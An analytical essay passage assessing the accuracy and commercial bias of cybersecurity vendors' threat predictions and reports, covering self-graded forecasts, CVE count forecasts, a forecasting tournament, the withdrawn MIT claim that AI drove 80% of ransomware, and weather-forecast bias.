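The most systematic look at these lists is Daniel Schatz's *Security Predictions 2016* (2016), an article for the professional association ISACA. Schatz ran threat and vulnerability management at Thomson Reuters at the time, so he was a reader of the lists and not a vendor. He collected 238 predictions for 2016 from 41 sources, mostly vendors. Only 187 were about threats. The other 51 were about the industry, such as a forecast that companies would hire more security chiefs.

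Schatz sorted the 187 predictions into 15 categories by hand, then ran software that groups predictions by the words they share. The software found 17 topics, broadly similar to the manual categories. The most widely shared worry was the "internet of things", meaning cameras, thermostats and other everyday devices connected to the internet. Organised crime and malware also came up often. The concern about denial-of-service attacks, which knock a website offline by flooding it with traffic, came only from IBM.

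Schatz did not check whether any of the predictions came true, but the industry's most common warning for 2016, about household devices, did. In October 2016 attackers hijacked such devices and used them to flood Dyn, a company that helps browsers find websites, and many popular sites became unreachable. Only IBM had stressed this form of attack, so a reader who followed the consensus would have expected trouble from the devices but perhaps not this kind.

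Schatz argues that security teams should treat the lists as the wisdom of a crowd, citing research that combining eight to twelve experts gives good results if their biases differ. Vendors have trouble meeting that condition because they all gain from fear. If one forecaster guesses 20 points too high and another 20 points too low, the errors cancel out, but if ten vendors all guess 20 points too high, the average is too, and their agreement makes it more convincing. Schatz does warn that the sources may be following a trend or reacting to recent news. The number of vendors that mention a threat also doesn't measure how much it will grow. Schatz found fewer predictions about mobile devices than in earlier years, which shows that vendors had lost interest in the subject, but not necessarily that attackers had.

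### Three companies' grades, marked again

Kaspersky, a Russian antivirus vendor, grades its predictions every year. Forrester, a research firm that sells advice to businesses, has published letter grades for some of its own. Rapid7, which sells security monitoring, reviewed its 2025 predictions in November 2025.

The table grades eleven of the companies' predictions by a stricter rule. A prediction passes if it named something that might not have happened that year and the company's evidence shows that it did. It fails if the company's own account shows that it didn't. "Unproven" means the evidence doesn't show whether it happened, and "no credit" means the prediction could hardly have failed.

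| Prediction | Company's grade | Number given | Strict grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kaspersky, 2024: a surge in state-sponsored attacks | Fulfilled | None | Pass |
| Kaspersky, 2025: C++ and Go become the commonest languages for malware | Fulfilled | A ranking | Unproven |
| Kaspersky, 2025: advanced hacking groups use deepfakes | Fulfilled | None | No credit |
| Kaspersky, 2025: those groups tamper with popular AI models | Not fulfilled | None | Fail |
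| Forrester, 2016: two chief executives resign over a breach | B | Two | Fail |
| Forrester, 2016: healthcare security budgets rise 6% | A− | 6% | Pass |
| Forrester, 2016: US presidential candidates debate cybersecurity | A | None | Pass |
| Forrester, 2020: a local government seeks disaster relief for ransomware | A | One | Unproven |
| Forrester, 2020: deepfakes cost businesses over $250 million | D | $250 million | Fail |
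| Rapid7, 2025: greater visibility helps security teams cope | None, but treated as right | None | No credit |
| Rapid7, 2025: criminals increasingly exploit unknown flaws | None, but treated as right | None | Unproven |

Kaspersky's *Advanced threat predictions for 2025* marks the prediction about state-sponsored attacks "fulfilled" and reports 25% more detections of advanced attacks from January to June 2024. Kaspersky counted these detections itself, and better detection could explain some of the rise, but this is at least a measurement. For most of the other predictions it marked "fulfilled", Kaspersky gives examples instead of measurements.

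Kaspersky predicted that the programming languages C++ and Go would "become the most common for malware development" in 2025. Checking this would require counting malware by language. In its review of the prediction, *Advanced threat predictions for 2026* (Kucherin, 2026) describes one group that spread malicious Go packages and used some C++ components, and a worm in npm, a library of JavaScript code. The claim may be true, but the JavaScript example does not support it.

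Kaspersky had expected advanced groups to use deepfakes of important people's voices and faces to trick employees. Kucherin's evidence is a campaign against South Korean targets that used military identity cards forged with AI. That fits the prediction's heading, "Deepfakes will be used by APT groups" (APT, for "advanced persistent threat", is the industry's name for such groups), but not the detailed forecast. If a doctored picture counts, the prediction had come true before Kaspersky made it, because the same document describes a hacker, allegedly from the North Korean group Lazarus, who applied for a job using an AI-altered photograph.

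Even so, some of Kaspersky's warnings were useful. It predicted more attacks on open-source software, the freely shared code that other programs rely on, and in 2025 a worm infected more than 500 npm packages, some with millions of downloads. But the prediction was hard to grade, because Kaspersky forecast increasing attacks in the heading and then wrote in the text that the number of attacks might not rise but the number of discoveries definitely would.

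Forrester's predictions look easier to check than Kaspersky's because they include numbers, and in 2016 Forrester boasted that it made detailed predictions that it could easily prove right or wrong. For its prediction about two chief executives, it counted the head of the Democratic National Committee and the prime minister of Iceland, admitted that neither was technically a chief executive, and gave itself a B. It gave itself a B− for predicting that a company's customer experience score would suffer after a breach, although it had no such score. Its healthcare forecast was much better. It predicted that budgets would rise by 6% and they rose by 8%, so it had the direction and rough size right.

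Forrester's *Reflections On 2020* defines an A as "We were right and we have proof". It gives an A to the prediction that a local government would seek disaster relief for ransomware, but it cites no local government that did. Its evidence is that several states budgeted for cybersecurity help and trained police and the National Guard to respond to attacks. Forrester also predicted 15% growth in anti-surveillance technology and gave itself a B without saying how much the market grew.

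The scale is generous. An F means the event didn't happen, while a D means the prediction was too early. But almost anything that hasn't happened might still happen, so a forecaster can nearly always choose a D over an F. Forrester gave a D to its prediction of $250 million in deepfake losses, which it called its "moonshot" and said was hard to confirm.

Rapid7's review has the least to grade. One of its three predictions was that security teams "should prepare for both the predictable and the unpredictable", which is advice. As evidence for its prediction about greater visibility, Rapid7's *2025 Cybersecurity Predictions* (2025) cites growth in the market for the kind of product Rapid7 sells and a satisfied customer, the New Zealand Automobile Association. The third prediction was a real forecast, that criminals would increasingly exploit zero-day flaws, which attackers find before the software's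 maker has a fix. Rapid7 names a serious case from 2025, in which a gang exploited Oracle's business software. But its examples go back to 2023 and it gives no yearly counts, so a reader can't tell whether there were more such attacks in 2025 than in 2024.

### Why "attacks will increase" nearly always passes

The grades for Kaspersky's yearly predictions improved quickly. *Advanced threat predictions for 2024* marked three of the company's eight predictions for 2023 as fulfilled, one as partly fulfilled and four as failures. Of the nine predictions for 2024, six were marked as fulfilled and one as partly fulfilled. For 2025, seven of the eight were marked as fulfilled.

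Kaspersky's predictions became easier to fulfil, though its analysts may also have got better at forecasting. For 2023, Kaspersky predicted another worldwide outbreak like WannaCry, the 2017 ransomware worm. It also predicted attacks on satellites, hacking by drone, and a move by advanced groups away from Cobalt Strike, a commercial tool for testing defences that criminals also use. All four predictions failed, and Kaspersky said so plainly. In five of the eight headings for 2025, it predicted that something would escalate, grow, increase, broaden or rise, and it marked all five as fulfilled.

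Examples alone can be enough to grade a prediction of this kind "fulfilled", and a large company will almost always have some. Kaspersky tracks more than 900 advanced groups and operations. Suppose each has a 1 in 300 chance of trying some new trick in a given year, independently of the others. The chance that at least one tries it is 1 − (299/300)^900, or about 95%. If one striking case is enough for a "fulfilled", the company's prediction will usually pass even when the trick is very rare.

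With proper counting, fewer such predictions would pass, but perhaps not many fewer, since most measures of cybercrime rise in most years. Counting would still change the grade sometimes. Kaspersky predicted "the rise of destructive attacks" for 2023, then reported fewer of them than in 2022. The prediction had therefore failed, but Kaspersky called it partly fulfilled because some of the attacks were significant.

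Companies can also repeat their predictions. Kaspersky predicted a return of rootkits, which hide in the core of an operating system, for 2024 and marked the prediction fulfilled. For 2025 it predicted more use of faulty drivers, a common way into that core, and marked that fulfilled too. For 2026 it is predicting more rootkits. Its satellite prediction failed in 2023 but is back on the 2026 list, which says only that satellites "may become a new target", a claim that is true whether or not they are attacked. Dark Reading's column *2017 security predictions through the rear window* found that eight of ten issues on a security list were still relevant a decade later, so a vendor could probably get a respectable grade by repeating a ten-year-old list.

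Kaspersky's newest list, for 2027, is similar. Attacks involving AI agents will become "increasingly common", and code that no human has reviewed will appear more often in companies, according to Gibson (2026) in *How AI is driving cybersecurity trends in 2027*. Both predictions are very likely true. A third is that the future of bug bounties, the rewards companies pay people who report flaws, remains uncertain.

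Other companies grade themselves no more strictly. The bug-bounty company Bugcrowd had predicted that people would "in 10 years" look back on the present as a defining period, and its *2025 security predictions retrospective* marked this "Validated" after one year. The cyber insurer Resilience had predicted that the largest incident of 2025 would involve a company most people had never heard of. Its *How our 2025 cybersecurity predictions held up* counts this as correct because of a breach at PowerSchool, which makes software for schools. But it doesn't compare PowerSchool with the year's other big incidents, such as the attack on Jaguar Land Rover, and its heading weakens the prediction to a little-known company having "a major cyber incident".

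Resilience correctly predicted that no hostile state would cause a nationwide internet outage in 2025, a forecast few vendors would make. An insurer gains customers when companies are afraid, but it also pays claims after a disaster, so it has more reason than an antivirus company to notice which disasters are unlikely. Resilience also admitted that a prediction flattering to its own industry, that insurers would push their customers into better security, had failed.

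A company can also look more accurate by publishing only some of its grades. Forrester's *How Accurate Were Our Predictions For 2025?* covers four hits and two misses from across the firm's research, several of them with specific numbers, but none about security. It omits a good, checkable security prediction from *Predictions 2025*, that a Western government would restrict an open-source component on national security grounds.

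### Predictions with a number and a public count

Some security forecasts are much easier to check. Newly discovered software flaws are listed in a public catalogue called CVE, and anyone can count the entries. *Vulnerability Forecasting* (2020) forecast the count, told readers which database to search and when, and invited them to fault the paper if the count fell outside the stated range.

The Forum of Incident Response and Security Teams (FIRST), a non-profit, now publishes a forecast of this kind every year. For 2025 it predicted between 41,000 and 50,000 new flaws, according to BetaNews' *Record-breaking number of vulnerabilities predicted for 2025* (2025). Quinn (2026) reported in *CVE Count Could Hit 100,000 This Year, Warn Researchers* that the total was just over 49,100. Infosecurity Magazine's *FIRST Forecasts Record-Breaking 50,000+ CVEs in 2026* (2026) reports an error of 7.48%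 for FIRST's yearly forecast.

The insurer Coalition forecasts the same count of software vulnerabilities and has more to gain from a high number. In 2024 its head of research said that organisations need someone to manage these vulnerabilities for them. Coalition predicted 34,888 for that year, according to Insurance Journal (2024). FIRST's forecast for 2025 was an 11% rise, which implies a 2024 total of about 41,000, so Coalition's forecast was roughly 15% too low. Coalition's forecast for 2023 was also too low, according to ProgramBusiness' *Common Software Vulnerabilities Predicted to Jump by 25% in 2024*. Two forecasts are a small sample, but both errors went against the company's interest.

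FIRST is having more trouble with 2026. In February the press reported a central forecast of 59,427, with a 90% chance that the total would fall between 30,012 and 117,673. The top of that range is nearly four times the bottom, so the total is unlikely to fall outside it. In May, *CVE 2026 Half-Year Forecast Update* (Gamblin, 2026) gave the February forecast as 43,757, reported that the count was running 46% above it, and raised the forecast for the year to 65,632. The new forecast is 10% above the February figure reported in the press and 50% above the one in the update. Jerry Gamblin is a co-author of FIRST's forecast, according to SecurityBrief, so this too is self-grading, but anyone can repeat the count. He attributes nearly all of the excess to two organisations that reported far more flaws than before, not to worse software.

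### Forecasts that came with a score

The White Hat Cyber Forecasting Tournament ran until June 2023 on Metaculus, a website where anyone can make forecasts and have them scored. *Findings From the White Hat Cyber Forecasting Tournament* (Brooks, Rosenzweig and Beck, 2023) describes 43 questions, such as whether hackers would successfully attack the 2022 men's football World Cup. Six had no clear answer, including some that relied on statistics that Emsisoft, Microsoft and Proofpoint had stopped publishing. Outsiders who want to check a vendor's forecast often depend on vendors for the data.

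Of the 31 yes/no questions that resolved, 30 resolved to "no". The exception was whether the United States would accuse Russia of a disinformation campaign aimed at the 2022 midterm elections. The forecasters gave the correct answer a probability above 50% on 28 of the 31.

Metaculus used a logarithmic score, where higher is better. For a yes/no question it is 1 plus the base-2 logarithm of the probability given to the correct answer. A forecast of 50% scores 0, certainty in the right answer scores 1, and a confident mistake scores well below 0. Questions about a number or date use a different scale, which goes up to about 6. These are the averages:

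| Type of question | Forecast | White Hat | All of Metaculus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes/no | Median forecaster | 0.43 | 0.29 |
| Yes/no | Weighted towards the best forecasters | 0.64 | 0.33 |
| Number or date | Median forecaster | 0.70 | 1.44 |
| Number or date | Weighted towards the best forecasters | 0.75 | 1.44 |

The cybersecurity forecasts look better than usual on yes/no questions and worse on numbers and dates, though only five questions were about numbers or dates. The comparison is fair only if the White Hat questions were as hard as the others on the site, and Brooks and colleagues say they can't tell whether they were.

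The results suggest that the yes/no questions were easy. Someone who knew nothing about cybersecurity and gave every event a 10% chance would have averaged 0.75, beating both the median forecaster and the weighted forecast. They would have earned 1 + log₂(0.9), or 0.85, on each of the 30 questions where the answer was "no", and 1 + log₂(0.1), or −2.32, on the single "yes". Even a flat 20% would have averaged 0.61. It is easy to pick a good number afterwards, but anyone could have reasoned beforehand that dramatic things rarely happen in any particular year.

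A forecaster who gave the right answer a 67% chance every time would score 0.43, the same as the median forecaster. So the crowd probably put the chance of these events well above 1 in 31, the share that came true, although a few bad misses could account for part of the gap. These forecasters had no security products to sell, so overestimating dramatic attacks may be an ordinary human mistake that a vendor could make without any commercial motive.

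Security professionals can also get forecasts wrong. In December 2021 researchers disclosed a serious flaw in Log4j, software used in a huge number of programs. The security blogger magoo (2021), in *Forecasting log4j worms*, asked twelve professionals whether a worm, a program that spreads by itself, would exploit the flaw within 90 days. They gave it a 66% chance, under a broad definition that made "yes" more likely. No such worm appeared, so their forecast received a Brier score of 0.43. Lower is better, and a forecast of 50% would have scored 0.25. Many of the panel were busy dealing with the flaw at the time.

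A calmer panel, made up almost entirely of security professionals, did much better. In September 2018 it gave a 1.64% chance that attackers would exploit a critical flaw in Chromium, the software behind Google's Chrome browser, that month. No attackers did, according to magoo's *Previous Forecasts*. The panel had data on past flaws and an interview with a former Google employee. Its question was also easier, because such attacks were rare.

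It is unclear whether security expertise helps with this kind of forecast. Chenette's master's thesis, *An Analysis Of Judgment Variability Amongst Cybersecurity Participants*, used 20 surveys to compare security professionals' forecasts with those of other IT workers. It concluded that the evidence did not support the claim that the professionals' judgments were distinct. This doesn't prove that there is no difference, and two groups can give similar answers for different reasons. IT workers also read the same vendors' reports. Still, the result gives some reason to doubt the idea behind the yearly lists, that experts forecast better than other people.

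Cyentia, a research firm that sells estimates of how likely an organisation is to have a security incident, has published tests of its own model. *Backtesting Incident Frequency Forecasts* describes three tests, starting from June 2021, June 2022 and June 2023. In each, Cyentia withheld the later data from the model, forecast a year ahead, and compared the forecast with what happened. The first forecast was the best. The second predicted a rise but underestimated how steep it would be. The third reflected the growth but may have missed a levelling-off at the end. In all three tests, the actual results fell within the model's range of uncertainty.

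Like the test of Almahmoud and colleagues' model, this one used past data, which is weaker evidence than a forecast published in advance, and results that stay within a forecast range mean little if the range is wide. But Cyentia showed potential customers a clear miss, an underestimate of the danger that its customers pay to understand. It promised to keep publishing such tests. In a later article, it called going back to check one's forecasts "fairly unheard of" in cybersecurity analysis.

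### The missing comparison

No published study seems to have compared vendors' and disinterested forecasters' answers to the same questions. The White Hat tournament had no control group of industry experts, and Brooks and colleagues recommend adding one next time. Chenette compared people by profession, not by what they stood to gain.

Without such a study, the strongest evidence that commercial interest distorts the yearly lists is in their choice of subjects. Sbampato saw this from the inside, and outsiders can easily see that the predictions match the companies' products. The evidence that vendors distort the likelihood or size of a threat is much weaker, because their lists hardly ever give a probability. When Coalition, Cyentia and Forrester did give numbers, each was too low at least once. The generous grading isn't good evidence of a sales motive either, since Forrester sells no antivirus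 software and graded itself as generously as Kaspersky did.

The study would not be hard to run. FIRST and Coalition already forecast the same public count, and researchers could ask vendors, insurers and academics for probabilities on similar questions. As soon as the forecasts came in, researchers could see whether vendors gave higher probabilities than the others, but finding out who was right would take longer. If vendors gave an average of 40% to events that happen 30% of the time, it would take about 84 independent questions for the gap to exceed two standard errors.

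## What vendors' threat reports leave out and overstate

One study comes close to making the missing comparison between vendors and people with nothing to sell, although it covers past attacks rather than forecasts. Security companies investigate hacking campaigns and publish some of their findings for free. Academics and officials rely on these reports because there is often no other source, so an attack that vendors leave out may also be missing from the evidence other people use to make forecasts.

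*A tale of two cybers* (Maschmeyer, Deibert and Lindsay, 2020) argues that vendors' free reports are mainly advertising. Vendors find it hard to prove that their products work, so they show their skill by analysing an impressive attack. A Kaspersky researcher described the aim as a "PR-coup". From statements like this and an interview with a researcher at a security company, the paper identifies three things that help an attack get into a report: an unusual technique, a prominent victim and a notorious attacker. Civil society (charities, activists and journalists) can't pay for expensive protection and can often be hacked with simple tricks, so Maschmeyer and colleagues expected vendors to neglect attacks on it.

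### Attacks on people who can't pay

Maschmeyer and colleagues collected 700 public reports on targeted attacks from 2009 to 2018, 629 from vendors and 71 from independent research centres. Only 82 of the vendors' reports, or 13%, discussed an attack on civil society, and only 22 made it their main subject. Maschmeyer and colleagues don't give the corresponding percentage for the independent centres. It is presumably much higher, because the best known of them, Citizen Lab at the University of Toronto, specialises in these attacks.

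When vendors blamed a government for an attack on civil society, they named China, Russia or Iran in 35 of 40 cases. The independent centres named one of those three in 6 of 17 cases, and the other 11 included attacks by Ethiopia, Mexico and Saudi Arabia. Vendors reported no attacks on civil society in South America and only three in Africa, all in Egypt. The independent centres reported twelve in five African countries.

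Both groups choose what to investigate, so Maschmeyer and colleagues also looked at requests for help from victims. Access Now, a digital rights group, runs a helpline for people who think they have been hacked. In its records from January 2016 to May 2018, cases are spread much more evenly around the world than in the vendors' reports, and many come from poorer countries that vendors hardly mention. No company selected these cases for marketing, though the records include only victims who knew about the helpline, and some may have been wrong about the cause of their trouble.

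The weakest part of the study is that nobody knows what share of targeted attacks was on civil society, so there is no true figure to compare with the 13%. If the true share was also about one in eight, the vendors' coverage was about right. Maschmeyer and colleagues said in advance that a "small proportion" would confirm their hypothesis and a majority would refute it, which leaves a wide range in between.

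### Three campaigns

The case studies help with this because there is some evidence of whom one group of hackers attacked. APT28, which American prosecutors have tied to Russian military intelligence, stole emails from the journalist David Satter and leaked them with false material mixed in. Citizen Lab found that civil society made up 21% of the targets in the wider phishing campaign, just behind governments at 24%. SecureWorks, a vendor, put the share at 36% in a similar campaign in 2016. Yet of 57 vendor reports on APT28, 42 did not mention civil society and only two made it a priority.

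In the second case, someone spent about $1,000 on a crude phishing campaign against Tibetan activists. No vendor reported it before or after Citizen Lab did. Six months later the vendor Recorded Future wrote about the same attacker, whose methods had become more sophisticated.

The third case is the most informative about motive. A group called Tropic Trooper attacked Tibetan activists as well as Asian governments and companies. Five vendor reports covered the group and none mentioned the activists, although two of the vendors had evidence that activists were targets. PwC's report cited Citizen Lab's earlier research on the group. Trend Micro's report listed a web address containing "tibetnews" among the technical details but did not discuss it. An analyst could easily overlook one address in a long list, but ignorance is a poor explanation for PwC's omission.

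### What else could explain the gap

This study is the closest the field has to a direct test of commercial bias. Maschmeyer and colleagues stated what they expected, examined all the reports they could find from a ten-year period, and compared vendors with publishers who had different motives. But two other causes would produce much the same pattern.

One reason vendors' threat reports leave out attacks on charities may be that vendors can't see them. Vendors learn about many attacks from software on their customers' computers, so they miss attacks on charities that can't afford it. The omission still comes from who pays, but nobody at the vendor has decided to leave anything out. Free protection for charities, which several vendors offer, would solve this problem, but it wouldn't help if vendors see the attacks and leave them out because they are useless for marketing.

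The other is the research centres' own mission. Citizen Lab looks for attacks on civil society, so comparing vendors with it exaggerates the gap, as Maschmeyer and colleagues acknowledge. All three case studies start from attacks that Citizen Lab had found. Ronald Deibert, one of the authors, directs Citizen Lab, and the study ends with a call for foundations to fund more independent research. So the authors also have a stake in the result, though they published their data for others to check.

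Vendors' private reports could help separate the explanations, because they are fuller and are sold to subscribers, who have already paid and need less persuading. If attacks on civil society appear much more often in the private reports than in the free ones, vendors are seeing them and choosing not to publicise them. If the attacks are equally rare in both, vendors probably don't see them, though subscribers may not want to read about charities either.

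The vendors' reports make this danger look smaller than it is. Maschmeyer and colleagues think this helps explain why Russia's interference in the 2016 American election surprised so many experts, who were watching for theft of secrets and attacks on power grids. That explanation may be partly hindsight. FireEye's 2014 report on APT28, the first by any vendor, had already said that the group targeted journalists and might use them to spread disinformation.

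### How 80% of ransomware became "AI-driven"

Vendors can also exaggerate a danger within a single report. In April 2025 two researchers at MIT's business school and two employees of Safe Security, which sells software for measuring cyber risk, published *Rethinking the Cybersecurity Arms Race*, a working paper on ransomware (Siegel, Zeijlemaker and colleagues, 2025). The paper attributed 2,272 of 2,811 ransomware attacks, or 80.83%, to attackers using AI. In the summary, this became the claim that AI "drives 80% of the ransomware attacks".

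To get the 2,272, they labelled eight gangs as AI users and then counted every attack those gangs made in 2024, whether or not there was any sign of AI in it. These are the gangs and the sources for the labels:

| Gang | Attacks in 2024 | Source cited for the label |
|---|---|---|
| LockBit | 815 | US cybersecurity agency's overview of the gang |
| RansomHub | 548 | US cybersecurity agency's overview of the gang |
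| Akira | 314 | Web page warning of AI-driven attacks in 2025 |
| BlackBasta | 189 | US cybersecurity agency's overview of the gang |
| ALPHV | 155 | US cybersecurity agency's overview of the gang |
| Cactus | 93 | A vendor's account of detecting the gang |
| DragonForce | 84 | Halcyon's page about one victim |
| FunkSec | 74 | A vendor's report on a gang "powered by AI" |

Only the FunkSec source has a title linking a gang's existing attacks to AI, and FunkSec made fewer than 3% of the 2,811 attacks. Siegel and colleagues classified 314 Akira attacks from 2024 based on a web page's prediction that the gang was "poised" to launch AI-driven attacks in 2025.

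The total of 2,811 is wrong as well. Siegel and colleagues present it as all recorded ransomware attacks, but it is exactly the number that ten gangs made in 2024, according to another table in the same paper. The ten are the eight above plus Play, with 340 attacks, and Medusa, with 199. The calculation was therefore:

2,272 / (2,272 + 340 + 199) = 80.83%

This figure is the eight gangs' share of attacks by only ten gangs, and it leaves out every other gang. The second table's heading describes all ten as "AI associated", and counting them all that way would have made the figure 100%.

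Other security researchers noticed different problems. TechRadar's *Well, that is awkward* reports Kevin Beaumont's objections that the paper gave no evidence for describing almost every major gang as using AI, and that it included Emotet, malware that had been gone for years. Marcus Hutchins complained on LinkedIn that the definition covered any gang known to use AI "for anything in any capacity", and that the authors never explained how they knew. He added that several of the gangs had disappeared before 2023. That last point is a fair criticism of the paper's examples, which include the 2017 outbreaks WannaCry and NotPetya as "AI-powered" attacks, but it doesn't affect the 80.83%, because all eight gangs in the count were active in 2024.

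Both critics also said, based on their own work tracking the gangs, that many gangs did not use AI. This is harder to establish than a lack of evidence that they did, because a criminal who asks a chatbot to improve a phishing email leaves no obvious trace in the victim's network.

Safe Security has a clear commercial interest, since fear of AI attacks helps to sell risk software. The paper cites the company's article about its own product when recommending AI tools for measuring risk. MIT also had some ties to the company. Safe Security's *Technical Advisory Board* page lists Michael Siegel, the lead author, but the paper's title page does not mention that role. Techzine reports that two MIT professors sit on the company's board and that the company funds the collaboration, though "board" here probably means the advisory one. Safe Security's *Business operations and technology leader Suja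 Chandrasekaran joins SAFE's Board of Advisors* also advertises algorithms "co-developed with MIT". The MIT researchers put their names to this figure, unlike the Purdue academics, who had objected to McAfee's trillion dollars.

After the criticism, MIT Sloan took down the paper, which it said it was updating. Siegel told reporters that the paper's main points included that AI use in ransomware was increasing and that "we should find a way to measure it". If there was not yet a way to measure AI use in ransomware, the paper's 80.83% figure could not have been a measurement of it.

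No revised version seems to have appeared, although Infosecurity Magazine's *Why 'AI-Powered' Cyber-Attacks Are Not a Serious Threat …Yet* described the withdrawal as temporary. MIT Sloan's article about the research, Church's *AI cyberattacks and three pillars for defense*, no longer mentions the figure, and in May 2026 its editor's note still said the paper was "being updated". According to Cybersecurity at MIT Sloan's *Newsletter #62* (2026), Siegel's research centre and two partners won a €700,000 grant in January 2026 for a project whose aims include distinguishing AI-driven threats from conventional ones. The paper needed to make that distinction before it could give a percentage.

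The figure still appears elsewhere. TechRadar's *Only 20% of ransomware is not powered by AI* had reported it as fact. When the same journalist covered the withdrawal, TechRadar neither mentioned nor corrected the earlier article, as Pixel Envy's *MIT Sloan Quietly Shelves A.I. Ransomware Study* pointed out.

### How attackers do use AI

There is good evidence that criminals use AI, and a bad statistic about a trend doesn't show that there is no trend. Forrester's *Vibe Hacking And No-Code Ransomware* describes an August 2025 report by the AI company Anthropic that a criminal had used its coding tool, Claude Code, to automate much of a data extortion campaign, including the search for weak points. Cybersecurity at MIT Sloan's *Newsletter #61* (2025) describes how two of Siegel's colleagues studied more than 70 incidents involving AI from 2023 to 2025. The incidents were a sample for a study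 of a United Nations treaty, not a full count, but each had some documentation, unlike most of the 2,272.

How common AI-powered ransomware is depends heavily on the definition. The narrowest definition covers only malware that itself runs an AI model. ESET announced in 2025 that it had found the first ransomware of this kind, but the malware turned out to be a research project at New York University. ESET replied that it was still the first known case, according to Slashdot's *First AI-Powered 'Self-Composing' Ransomware Was Actually Just a University Research Project*. If so, almost no ransomware met this definition in 2024. A broader definition covers attacks in which AI did some of the work, such as writing the emails. Siegel and colleagues used the broadest, which covers any attack by a gang that has ever used AI. Under that definition, 80% might even be too low by now.

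The largest recent dataset comes from Verizon, a telecoms company that also sells security services. Its 2026 report analysed more than 22,000 confirmed breaches. In 31% of them, attackers got in by exploiting a software flaw, up from 20% a year earlier, according to Security Point Break (2026). Flaws overtook stolen passwords as the most common way in for the first time in the report's 19 years. Verizon's *Vulnerability exploitation top breach entry point, 2026 industry-wide DBIR finds* (2026) credits AI with speeding up attacks "from months to hours".

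The 31% figure covers all breaches that began with an exploited flaw, with or without AI. But Verizon (2026) said in its press release that nearly a third of breaches start this way "in an AI world", and some readers thought the figure was specifically about AI. China's state broadcaster published *AI-related data breaches surpass stolen credentials in cyber incidents, report says* (CGTN, 2026). Thailand's national cybersecurity team made the same mistake in *Verizon DBIR Report Reveals AI Assisted Exploitation and Cyberattacks* (ThaiCERT, 2026), whose full headline links 31% of breaches to AI-assisted attacks. ThaiCERT is a public body that sells nothing, so even official sources with no commercial stake can repeat errors that come from a vendor's loose wording.

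Even if AI caused the whole increase since the previous year, it would explain 11 of the 31 percentage points. It probably caused less, because the number of known software flaws has been rising anyway and a single flaw in a popular product can produce hundreds of breaches. Verizon also changed how it sorts cases, which explains part of the fall in stolen passwords to 13%.

Verizon also found that attackers apply AI across an average of 15 techniques, according to TeckNexus' *Verizon's 2026 Data Breach Investigations Report*. This suggests that attackers who use AI use it widely, but it doesn't show how many do. National Law Review's *Verizon's 2026 Data Breach Investigations Report Highlights* (2026) is calmer, describing attacks as much like those of earlier years, with some new methods such as AI-improved malware.

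Officials have mostly been more careful about timing than the MIT paper, which claimed that AI was already driving four-fifths of ransomware in 2024. If that were true, it would be strange for the British to forecast AI-powered ransomware attacks on critical infrastructure by 2028.

This evidence suggests that criminals did use AI in 2025, mainly to do familiar things faster, and that nobody has a reliable figure for the share of attacks involved. All of Verizon's data come from 2025, before the latest AI models, so the share could be much higher now.

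### Whether AI companies' reports deserve more trust

AI companies can see what attackers type into their models, and incident responders can't. OpenAI and Anthropic publish reports on criminals they have caught this way. Forrester's *AI Vendor Threat Research And Cybersecurity's Cynicism Problem* argues that security professionals shouldn't dismiss these reports as marketing, as many do.

Forrester mainly argues that nothing can replace the evidence in these reports, so a security team that ignores it will learn about new methods later than it could have. The reports are also less sensational than the critics suggest. They mostly describe criminals adding AI to old methods such as phishing, and a company that only wanted to frighten people would presumably have reported something more exotic. The company also admits that criminals misused its own product, which most security vendors avoid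 doing until forced to.

Forrester concedes that the reports are also marketing. In each one, the company tells customers that it detected and stopped the attackers. A story about a model that can hack may also advertise the model's capabilities. Forrester also has a commercial interest, since it sells security advice and recommends using the reports to "get more budget".

The argument gives good reason to read the reports and to believe that the incidents they describe took place. It gives much weaker reason to draw conclusions about how common such incidents are. An AI company sees only its own users and reports on some of those it catches. Criminals who run a freely downloadable model on their own computers don't appear in any company's logs. A company could make its reports more useful by saying how many accounts it investigated, how many it banned, and how it chose the cases it wrote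 about.

### Gaps between reports and errors inside them

Readers can usually correct exaggeration within a report (threat inflation) more easily than omission. Anyone with the MIT paper could add up the attacks by the eight gangs and get 2,272. This was possible only because Siegel and colleagues printed their tables, which McAfee did not do for its trillion-dollar figure.

Selection bias is harder, because every report can be accurate and the picture still be wrong. A reader could check all 57 vendor reports on APT28, find no errors, and come away thinking that the group rarely bothers with journalists. To correct the picture, the reader would need to know how much likelier vendors are to report some attacks than others. Suppose, as a simplification, that each vendor report describes one attack, so that 13% of reported attacks are on civil society. The true share then depends on how much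 vendors favour other victims:

| How much likelier vendors are to report other attacks | True share on civil society |
|---|---|
| Equally likely | 13% |
| Twice as likely | 23% |
| Five times as likely | 43% |

Readers can't tell from the 629 reports which row is right, and reading more vendors' reports won't help if all the vendors have the same kind of customers. A source that finds its cases in a different way, such as Access Now's helpline, does help, because its gaps are unlikely to be the same as the vendors'.

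## Weather forecasters and stock analysts, where the effect of a stake has been measured

Weather forecasting and stock analysis allow a comparison that cybersecurity does not, because forecasters with and without a stake judge the same events every day. Commercial weather companies and the National Weather Service, a US government agency, publish the chance of rain for the same town on the same day, and a rain gauge soon shows whether it rained. Analysts at several banks rate the same company's shares, and often only one of those banks earned a fee for selling the shares to the public. The share price a year later shows whose advice was better, but luck also affects share prices, so researchers need many ratings to see a pattern.

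### The chance of rain

The Weather Channel is a commercial American television network and website. Bickel and Kim (2008), in *Verification of The Weather Channel Probability of Precipitation Forecasts*, compared its forecasts with rainfall records at 42 places between November 2004 and January 2006. It gave a 20% chance of rain for the same day 4,930 times, and rain fell on only 5.5% of those occasions. When its same-day forecasts gave a chance from 40% to 90%, rain fell about as often as forecast. Across all same-day forecasts, the average stated chance was 23.2%, and rain fell 18% of the time.

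The usual explanation for overstating the chance of rain is commercial. In a magazine article quoted in Sharp's *tut tut tut looks like rain* (2012), the statistician Nate Silver argued that people don't mind an unexpectedly nice day but curse the forecaster when rain ruins a picnic. Bruce Rose, a former vice president of the Weather Channel, told Silver that with an unbiased forecast "we'd probably be in trouble". Silver describes this as catering to viewers in another passage, which Curry reproduces in *the weatherman is not a moron* (2012). ForecastWatch's *Best Sellers* (2019) gives the same explanation and reports that its founder, Eric Floehr, found the bias at both the Weather Channel and its rival AccuWeather, while the National Weather Service's forecasts were closer to the truth.

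Bickel and Kim give a more mundane explanation, based partly on what Rose told them while he worked at the company. The Weather Channel's forecasters could not edit the probability directly. They changed the description, for example from "partly cloudy" to "isolated thunder", and software then changed the numbers as little as possible to match. Any chance up to 29% counted as dry, so the software seems to have treated 5% and 25% as nearly equivalent.

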